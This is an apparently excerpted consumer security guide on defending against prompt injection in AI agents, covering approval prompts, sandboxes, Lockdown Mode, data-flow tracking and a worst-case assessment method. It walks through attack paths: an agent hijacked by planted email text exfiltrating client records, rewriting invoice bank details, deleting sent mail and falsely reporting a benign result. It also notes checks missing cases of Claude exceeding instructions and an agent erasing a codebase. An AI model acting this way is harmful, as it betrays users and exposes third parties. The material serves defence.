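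Even a user who reads every approval prompt carefully can approve a leak if it happens in stages. Suppose a user doesn't want a client list to leave their business. The agent asks to copy the list into a project folder, and later asks to share that folder with a builder who needs a drawing. The user approves both requests because each is reasonable on its own, but together they disclose the list to the builder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't reveal this problem. It recommends that an approval prompt restate what the user wanted, show the combined consequence of the actions, and apply only to the exact action described.

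### When a prompt is worth having

Despite these results, approval prompts let users apply knowledge that no software has, such as whether they owe a plumber $400. People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they are evidently reading them.

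Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are quick to check, so it makes sense to save confirmation prompts for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending, paying, sharing and permanently deleting. The prompt should show the recipient and the full content exactly as the tool will send them. If it shows only the agent's description, a deceived agent could describe a leak as a routine reply. Users can get the same check by giving the agent no sending tool and sending its drafts themselves from the app they normally use.

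By contrast, Anthropic's users may now see few permission prompts. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed. The check is a clear improvement for a user who would otherwise click through every prompt.

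The check is a language model, so it makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't remove the agent's ability to take them. To make the check harder to manipulate, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the results of those calls, where planted text would be. The version in that article still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. After later improvements, the check missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

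### Why a sandbox has to limit both files and network access

A sandbox for a coding agent should restrict which files its commands can open and which network addresses they can contact. The computer enforces these limits, so they hold even if a prompt injection deceives the model. Both are needed, because without the network limit a command could send out any file it can read, and without the file limit it could change system files to get around the network limit.

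Suppose the agent can open only its project folder but can contact any website. It can't reach the user's tax records or saved passwords, but planted text could make it send the project's code to an attacker, along with any keys in the folder.

If the agent can contact only a few websites but can read and change any file, it may be unable to send the user's tax records straight to an attacker. But it could delete them, or change a script that the computer runs every time the user signs in. That script would run outside the sandbox with normal internet access, so it could send the records to the attacker.

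With both limits in place, the agent can still damage the project and leak its contents through a permitted site. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that Codex users can turn internet access on or off, list the permitted sites and choose which types of web request to allow. Allowing only requests that fetch pages prevents ordinary uploads, but the agent can still put data in the web address it requests. Data can also leave through a permitted site if an attacker can have an account there. For example, an agent that downloads software from a code-hosting site might be able to publish to the same site.

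The main drawback of a sandbox is inconvenience. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users may then grant more and more access until little isolation remains.

A sandbox around commands may not cover connectors, so a sandboxed agent with a mail connector might still send email. The sandbox also stops protecting users when they run the agent's code outside it. They can reduce this risk by reading the agent's changes first, or at least by running the code on a computer that has no valuable keys.

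### Spending limits and backups

A spending limit works best when a bank or card issuer enforces it, because a prompt injection that deceives the agent can't change the bank's limit. The limit has to cover total spending. A cap of $50 per purchase still lets a deceived agent spend $1,000 in 20 purchases, while a prepaid card with $50 on it limits the loss to $50. Even with a spending limit, an attacker may still be able to get the user's address and past orders from the shop account.

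Backups can restore files lost to an agent's mistakes as well as to attacks. Geambasu and colleagues cite an agent that erased a codebase while trying to fix an authorisation problem. Auto mode lets Claude edit files in a project without the automated check, and Anthropic notes that users can review those edits through version control. A folder without version control needs a backup before the agent starts work.

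### How Safe Url checks a web address

OpenAI's Safe Url check limits what ChatGPT can send out through the web addresses it loads. OpenAI says a simpler defence, a list of trusted sites, isn't enough because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address that begins with a trusted name may lead to an attacker's server. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, which could teach people to click through warnings.

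Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address is in OpenAI's index of public web pages, which is built by a program that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it is, ChatGPT can load the page automatically. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

The forecast page for Port Isaac, for example, would load without a warning if its full address were in the index. If planted text led ChatGPT to add the user's sign-in code to that address, the new address would almost certainly not be in the index, because nobody would have published it.

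The check also affects links the user might click. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search link ending in "London", which reveals to the site where the user lives. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to them. A warning therefore doesn't always mean something is wrong, and the user has to read the address to decide.

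A fully deceived model can still choose among public addresses, and each choice may reveal a little information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address, but adds that limited leakage would remain possible. It also warns that developers at OpenAI might build a feature without knowing about the check. Safe Url does not guarantee the content of the page itself, which can still be false or harmful.

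### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode goes further by removing features. According to OpenAI, it does so deterministically, which means that the restrictions don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Users with eligible personal accounts can switch it on under Settings and then Security. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
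| Web browsing | Uses stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Can't use the network, even with the user's approval |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, although users can still upload files |
| Finances and shopping agents | Off |
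| Memory, file uploads and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode's effect on other apps on personal accounts is harder to predict. The June 2026 announcement includes live connectors among the features that the mode limits or turns off. The help page says that the mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change things in them, when these conflict with its protections, but doesn't list which actions conflict. Users should check what each connected app can still do after they switch the mode on.

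In company workspaces, administrators choose the apps, and OpenAI gives them a ranking of app actions by exfiltration risk. An individual can use the same ranking to decide which apps to connect.

| Risk | App actions |
|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an app the user has no reason to trust |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when it is unclear who can see the result |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
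| Medium | Reading through a trusted app, which changes nothing but may supply the data for a leak |
| Medium | Searching an index that an administrator manages, which needs fewer outside requests but may still expose private data |

The list has no low-risk category. By this ranking, adding an event to a calendar that only the user's household can see is medium risk, while adding one to a club's calendar with unknown subscribers is high risk.

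OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, planted text can still enter through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also says data may still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, so anyone who also uses Codex has to restrict it separately. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to drop the protection just when a task needs the web.

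When OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations, it said most users didn't need the feature. That seems right for people who mainly ask general questions. Lockdown Mode makes more sense for a session about medical records or a legal dispute, where live web access adds little.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features, including internet access for Codex. *Elevated Risk labels* explains that these features carry risks, most commonly prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. The label informs the user but doesn't block anything. OpenAI's standard warranties don't cover labelled features, and the company may remove a label once it considers the risk reasonably mitigated.

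Anthropic's auto mode is the closest comparison, but it checks each action and leaves the tools connected. The options Microsoft reportedly added to Copilot after EchoLeak can also restrict outside communication. People who use Gemini or another assistant can look for similar settings, mainly ones that turn off live web access, outside images and changes to connected apps.

### How data-flow tracking blocks a leak

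Lockdown Mode closes a channel to all data, including harmless data. Data-flow tracking is more selective, because it labels information as it enters a session and checks the labels before a tool sends anything out. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes one such system, FIDES, which the company released in May.

FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and, separately, by how confidential it is. When the agent combines several pieces of information, the session takes the strictest label of each kind. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on a public software project:

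| What the agent does | Labels on the session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stranger's bug report containing planted text | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Follows the planted text and opens a file of keys | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Tries to post the keys as a public comment | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public information |
| Tries to change a project file instead | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because that tool refuses untrusted sessions |

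The keys stay private even though the model followed the attacker's instructions throughout. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a second model that has no tools. This resembles splitting the work between sessions, and it requires an extra model call.

FIDES's protection depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public. The rules can also be too strict, since one stranger's message makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Developers can replace a block with an approval prompt, but people may then approve actions without reading them. Microsoft calls FIDES experimental and doesn't publish measurements of its overhead.

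### What GAAP guarantees and costs

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system for personal assistants. GAAP tracks individual items, such as a passport number, and lets the user decide who may receive each one.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check in for a flight. The model writes a plan that refers to the user's "date of birth" without containing the date. GAAP looks up the date, labels it and checks whether the user has allowed this airline to receive it. If no decision is on record, GAAP asks the user and saves the answer. If planted text changed the plan to send the date somewhere else, GAAP would find no permission for that recipient and ask the user before sending anything.

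GAAP also keeps a record of past disclosures. If the airline has the passport number and the user later asks the agent to email the check-in confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number.

The guarantee covers confidentiality even if an attacker controls the model, but it has several exclusions:

- GAAP doesn't protect private details the user types into the request.
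- It doesn't prevent deletions, false answers or other harm that discloses nothing.
- It doesn't stop a leak that the user has approved.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every disclosure. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement each let five kinds of attack succeed on some tasks. But the researchers set many permissions in advance and handled the remaining requests themselves, so the test doesn't show how GAAP would perform with a user who approves everything.

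| Measure | Agent without protection | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running two standard sets of tasks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Tasks completed | Baseline | Up to 10 percentage points fewer |

In a separate test of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save earlier answers. New users would get more questions because GAAP would have few saved answers to reuse. Saving answers also helps within a single task, and it cut the number of questions in one early task from 57 to seven. Frequent questions could still lead users to approve automatically, a habit that Anthropic measured, although GAAP's questions are easier to judge than a technical command because each one names the information and the recipient.

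Users can't switch on FIDES or GAAP in a finished assistant. FIDES is for developers who build agents with Microsoft's toolkit. GAAP is a command-line prototype with public code, so a programmer could experiment with it. It works best when someone has described how each connected tool handles data, and it isn't meant for coding agents, whose improvised commands are harder to track than calls to a fixed set of tools.

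## Working out the worst case before connecting a tool

Without a system such as GAAP, users have to limit the possible damage by choosing an assistant's tools carefully. Permission screens, tool lists and help pages usually contain enough information to do this without technical testing.

### The eight steps

1. Write down what the agent is for. "Find unpaid invoices and draft reminders" is more useful than "help with email", because it shows which tools the agent needs.
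2. List every tool the agent will have in the session, including those built into the product, such as web access, memory and the ability to run code.
3. For each tool, note who can write to it, what it can read, and what it can send or change. If an answer is unclear, assume the worst.
4. Combine the answers. The agent has all of these abilities at once, whichever tool each one comes from.
5. Assume that the agent obeys the attacker, and trace the most damaging path. Start from each place where a stranger can write, and look for damage as well as theft.
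6. Rate the loss by its size, whether the user could reverse it, the harm to other people and the chance that someone would notice.
7. Remove or limit one capability and trace the path again. If the attacker could do the same thing with another tool, limit that one too.
8. Connect the tools, connect them with limits, or decline.

The list of tools is easy to get wrong because one connector can contain many tools. GitHub's official connector has more than 90, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An assistant that operates the computer's screen may also reach programs the user never approved. Anthropic warns that if Claude clicks a link in an email app, the link may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't given Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but the link still opens, and that can be enough to send data out.

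Private data may also go to companies the user hasn't considered. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from a connected app in its web searches, and that an app may receive details from the conversation or from ChatGPT's memory. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* estimates that 189 of 487 Claude connectors pass some requests to another AI service. These transfers are part of how the products normally work, but anyone handling a client's confidential material should include them in the notes for step 3.

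PromptArmor's *The risks of connectors in your AI applications* gives an example of a path that appears only at step 4. A customer plants text in a support request, and the agent replies with a confidential article from the company's internal system.

An attack path ends only at something the agent can't do. A written instruction not to share bank details doesn't block the path, and neither does a good security record. A request for approval blocks it only if the user will see the whole action and is likely to read it.

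Approval settings differ in how much they leave to the software. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from asking before every use of an app to allowing all supported actions without asking. With "Allow read actions", the agent can collect private data without asking, but must ask before making changes. With "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT also decides which changes are minor enough to make without asking. In Claude, users can switch connectors on or off for each conversation, according to Anthropic. Switching off a connector that the task doesn't need is better than relying on approval prompts.

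### A scale for rating the loss

The scale below is original to this reference and is meant for comparing set-ups. Nobody has tested how well it predicts real losses. The worst path gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 in each row, and its total is the sum of those scores.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A nuisance | Days of work, or money the user would miss | A threat to the user's savings or livelihood |
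| Reversibility | The user can undo it quickly | The user can undo part of it, or needs help | Nobody can undo it |
| Harm to others | None | Inconvenience | Lost money or exposed secrets |
| Chance of being noticed | Within a day | Within weeks, or only by checking | Probably never |

A total of 0 to 3 is low, and the user can reasonably connect the tools. A total of 4 or 5 is medium, and the user should look for another limit and then decide whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk. A total of 6 or more is high, and the user should change the set-up or decline. A loss that scores 2 for both size and reversibility always counts as high, because a person may never recover from it.

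The score doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, since you assume in step 5 that one succeeds. The score also depends on the person, because losing £500 may be a nuisance to one user but a month's food budget to another.

OpenAI's ranking of app actions measures only how easily data could escape through a particular action. It doesn't account for whose data it is or whether a fraudulent payment could follow, so a user could check the tools against it at step 3 and still need a scale like this one at step 6.

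### A freelancer's all-in-one assistant

Gareth, an invented example, is a freelance web developer in Swansea. He wants an agent to handle routine email, prepare invoices, book travel and help maintain a website for a veterinary practice. The practice's booking system holds the names, addresses and phone numbers of 6,000 pet owners.

The simplest option is one assistant on his laptop with access to everything:

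| Tool | Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can send or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Anyone who has his address | Nine years of mail, including sign-in codes | Send and delete mail in his name |
| Invoice folder | Gareth, and suppliers whose files he saves there | Clients' details and his bank details | Edit invoices |
| Signed-in browser | The owner of any site it visits, and people who post there | Every account that is signed in | Book, pay, post and fill in forms |
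| Command line, with the practice's code | Authors of the software packages it uses | The code and a key to the practice's server | Run programs, change the website and contact outside addresses |

Combined, these tools give the agent untrusted content, private data and several outbound channels. The worst path might be:

1. An attacker emails Gareth, supposedly to ask for a quote. The email contains planted text.
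2. Gareth asks for a summary of his new mail, and the agent reads the email.
3. Following the planted text, the agent finds the server key, copies the pet owners' records and sends them to the attacker.
4. It finds three unpaid invoices worth £9,400, changes the bank details and emails them to the clients from Gareth's address.
5. It deletes the sent messages and tells Gareth that he has one promising enquiry.

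Gareth could lose his main client and much of his income, so the size is 2. Reversibility is also 2 because nobody can make the records private again, and harm to others is 2 because thousands of other people are affected. He would probably learn of the fraud when the clients insisted they had paid, so the chance of being noticed is 1. The total is 7.

Gareth needs to separate the tasks, because removing one capability doesn't help him much. If he disconnects the mail tool, the agent can still send mail through the signed-in browser. If he also removes the browser, the agent can still send the records out with a command.

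### Three separate set-ups

For email and invoices, Gareth uses an agent with a read-only mail connector and switches off web access, memory, file creation and code execution. The agent drafts email replies in the chat, and he copies them into his mail program. It works out what each client owes, but he enters the amounts in his invoicing software, which adds his bank details from a fixed template. He moves the sign-in emails for his bank and web hosting to an address the agent can't read.

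In the worst remaining path, a planted email makes the agent give him a false account number for a supplier, and he pays £600 to a thief. The bank may recover some of the money, and the supplier will eventually ask why he hasn't paid. This path scores 1 on each part of the scale, for a total of 4. He can reduce the risk further by comparing the bank details with an earlier invoice before he pays.

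That score holds only if the app has no way to send data out. If it loads images from outside sites, for example, an attacker could steal nine years of clients' correspondence without anyone noticing, and the score would be 7. If Gareth can't rule this out, he should leave the mailbox disconnected and paste in only the messages he needs help with.

For travel, he uses an assistant with no connectors in a browser window where he isn't signed in to anything. He gives it dates and cities but not the client's name, then books the ticket himself on a site whose address he types in. An attacker could learn his dates or steer him towards an expensive hotel. This scores 0 for size, 1 for reversibility, 0 for harm to others and 2 for the chance of being noticed, because he might never know he had overpaid.

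Working on the client's code is the hardest task to make safe. Gareth first asks the practice for permission, since the code and the records aren't his to put at risk. He gives the agent a copy of the public information pages in a sandbox without network access. The agent can't reach the booking system, its records or the server key. Gareth downloads any software packages himself, reads each change and publishes it from outside the sandbox.

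Planted text in a package's documentation could still lead the agent to add a link to a fake booking page, and Gareth might miss it. He could restore the old page but couldn't undo the harm to visitors who had already entered their card details. The score is 1 for size, 1 for reversibility, 2 for harm to others and 1 for the chance of being noticed. Following the booking link himself after each update is a quick additional check. If the agent could also edit the booking system, a mistake in his review might expose all 6,000 records, so he edits that system himself.

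| Set-up | Worst loss left | Score | Convenience given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one | Clients' records, invoice payments and his main contract | 7, high | None |
| Email and invoices | £600 paid to a false account | 4, medium | Automatic sending and finished invoices |
| Travel | An overpriced booking | 3, low | Automatic booking and calendar entries |
| Client's code | A fake link on a public page | 5, medium | Help with the booking system, package installation and publishing |

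The set-ups protect Gareth only if they stay separate. Anthropic says Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it, so he would have to check that the mail connector is off whenever he plans a trip. If he used a different assistant for travel, he wouldn't have to remember to check. He should also avoid sharing files between the set-ups, because an agent can carry planted text from one to another.

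He gives up some useful automation, and copying replies by hand will be tedious on busy days. But most of the possible harm from the all-in-one set-up would fall on the practice and its customers, who would gain almost nothing from his convenience.

### One set-up to accept and one to decline

Someone who wants to compare bicycle locks can use a web assistant with no access to accounts, files or memory. The assistant reads strangers' text and can send information out, but it has nothing private except the question. The worst result is probably that the user buys a poor lock, which scores about 3. The score would change if the user pasted in a medical letter or relied on the assistant's answer to invest a pension.

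A more tempting setup is an agent that watches the inbox and pays bills as they arrive. ChatGPT can already start a task when a new Gmail message comes in, although OpenAI says the task pauses if an action needs approval. An agent could pay bills unsupervised only in a product that allowed that pause to be removed.

An attacker could then start the agent by sending an email while the owner is asleep. The email might not need planted instructions, because a convincing fake bill could be enough. If the agent can use the owner's savings and the bank can't recover the money, the loss scores 2 for size and 2 for reversibility. Even if no one else suffers and the owner notices within weeks, the total is 5, which is still a high rating.

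The user should decline this set-up. *Agents Rule of Two* also excludes it, because the paper requires supervision for an agent with all three properties. More generally, Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* advises users to keep financial documents out of Claude's reach and to be careful about letting it work on sites that handle money. A safer version would list the bills due each week and let the user pay them in the bank's app. Regular bills can go on direct debit without an agent.

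### How often connectors change after approval

An assessment describes the tools only as they were when the user checked them. In July 2026, a Russian news report, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), claimed in its headline that permissions had changed for a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors in six weeks. The figure comes from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which found changes in 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%).

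But PromptArmor counted changes of any kind, including a reworded description or a different input. Its more detailed figures show far fewer changes in permissions:

| Change between mid-May and the end of June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permissions requested | 86 |
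| Connectors that changed the addresses they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

The 86 new permissions came from at most 3.4% of the connectors, and probably from fewer, because the connector for Brex, a finance service, added 16 and Slack's went from one to 34. Some of the additions may only have been changes in what a connector's listing disclosed. PromptArmor's figures show Dropbox starting with no permissions and ending with eight, but OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, a notice from April 2026, already listed seven for ChatGPT's Dropbox app, including permission to change and share files. PromptArmor may have been tracking a different version.

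The headline therefore overstates how often permissions changed, but a connector can become more dangerous without a new permission. Google Drive's connector, for which PromptArmor lists no new permissions, grew from 35 tools to 47, and the new tools could delete, share, upload and overwrite files. A connector's instructions can also affect where data goes. The instructions for Aleph, a finance tool, told agents to send feedback whenever its results were wrong or incomplete, and PromptArmor notes that this feedback could contain sensitive data.

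The "nine minutes" in PromptArmor's title is the average time between changes across all the connectors combined. That is about 6,700 changes over six weeks, 310 of them to the connector for Datadog, a monitoring service. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound frequent.

Two independent researchers studied the official public registry of MCP servers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days and about 19% within 89 days. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, and three quarters of those he observed repeatedly never changed. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, reports that 51.1% of servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. These were about 21% of all servers in the registry, since most had published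 only one version.

Kraishan also found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved to a different internet host. In his view, most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor the user's app can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record definitions of individual tools, so both studies miss many of the changes PromptArmor counted. None of the three shows how many changes were malicious.

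Users often get no warning when a tool changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, says current apps don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says almost all of them enable new tools automatically. ChatGPT is at least partly an exception. A reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in the OpenAI forum thread *MCP App updates / notification* says ChatGPT keeps a fixed copy of an approved app's tools until an administrator publishes the update. A reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, says ChatGPT keeps using the old tool descriptions until the new version is released. This delays a change, but an individual user may still not hear about it.

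### When to repeat the assessment

Repeat the assessment when:

- you add a tool, or let the agent work unattended for the first time;
- a connector asks you to reconnect, or its tool list has changed;
- the assistant gains a feature or changes a default, such as when it asks for approval;
- an account starts to hold something more sensitive, such as papers for a divorce or a house purchase.

Checking the tool lists monthly is also sensible. At Bharti's rate of 11.9% in 30 days, someone with five connectors has about a 47% chance that at least one will change in a month, if the changes are independent. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to estimate how likely it is to change again. Bharti found that this works poorly for deciding which to recheck, because many changes come from servers that are new or haven't changed before. A person with five connectors can check them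 all, though a company with hundreds may have to prioritise anyway. A saved screenshot of each tool list makes the comparison quick.

Help pages can be out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic's *General questions* described most of its connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack as read-only. By December, an Anthropic help page gave sending Slack messages as an example of what connectors could do. A server's popularity isn't a reliable guide to its security either. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security weaknesses his scanner detected.

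A new model doesn't by itself require a new assessment, because step 5 already assumes the model will obey the attacker. It is still worth checking whether the same update added any tools.

### What to do if you suspect an attack

Anthropic tells users of its browser assistant to stop a task immediately if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also lists a task that expands beyond what the user asked for as a warning sign. The first sign may come later, for example when the user receives a password reset they didn't request or a friend asks about a strange email.

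If the user responds to a prompt injection by changing a password before removing the deceived agent's access to the mailbox, the agent may be able to pass on the new sign-in code.

1. Stop the task and keep a copy of the conversation. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* notes that a side panel in ChatGPT shows which tools the agent called and what data it sent them.
2. Disconnect the agent from every account it could reach. Setting an app to "Always ask" isn't enough, because this doesn't disconnect it.
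3. Revoke the agent's tokens at the other service too. On a Google account, open the page of linked apps, choose "Access to your Google Account", select the app, then "See details" and "Remove access".
4. End sessions on devices you don't recognise. If the agent used your browser, sign out of the websites it could open.
5. Change exposed passwords and replace exposed keys, starting with the mailbox. If the agent could run commands, do this from a different device.
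6. Check the mailbox for forwarding rules, filters and sent messages that you didn't create.
7. Delete false notes from the agent's memory, and check its scheduled tasks and instruction files.
8. Warn anyone the attack may have affected.

It is worth disconnecting a tool in both the AI app and the connected service, because products handle disconnection differently. Anthropic deletes its copy of a connector's token when the user disconnects, and says the user can also revoke access at the other service. According to *Disconnect from Claude*, a help page from the pricing service PriceLabs, disconnecting in Claude stops tool calls in future chats but leaves the permissions at PriceLabs unchanged.

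The notes from step 3 of the assessment show which passwords and keys the agent could have read. Google advises people who think someone else is signed in to their account to change any passwords saved in it, as well as the passwords of other services that use the same password or email address.

Google's *Gmail security tips* lists the settings that could let an attacker keep reading or misusing a mailbox:

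| Gmail settings tab | What to check |
|---|---|
| Forwarding and POP/IMAP | Forwarding to an address you don't know, or unfamiliar POP or IMAP settings |
| Filters and Blocked Addresses | Filters that forward or delete mail |
| Accounts and Import | Other people with access, and unfamiliar addresses under "Send mail as" or "Check mail from other accounts" |
| General | A changed signature or automatic reply |

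Scheduled emails and the trash are also worth checking. Even if Google's list of recent security events shows nothing unusual, the account may not be safe, because the agent used access the user had approved and may have worked in the user's own browser.

If the agent could send mail, you should warn people by phone or from another account. Gareth, for example, should tell his clients not to pay any invoice with new bank details until they have spoken to him, and he should call the veterinary practice at once if the agent could reach its records or server key. Google also recommends checking that nobody has given your bank or the government instructions in your name, such as to open an account or transfer money. You should report the attack to the assistant's maker, and if you think a linked app has misused your data, you can use Google's "Report this app" option on the page where you remove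 the app's access.
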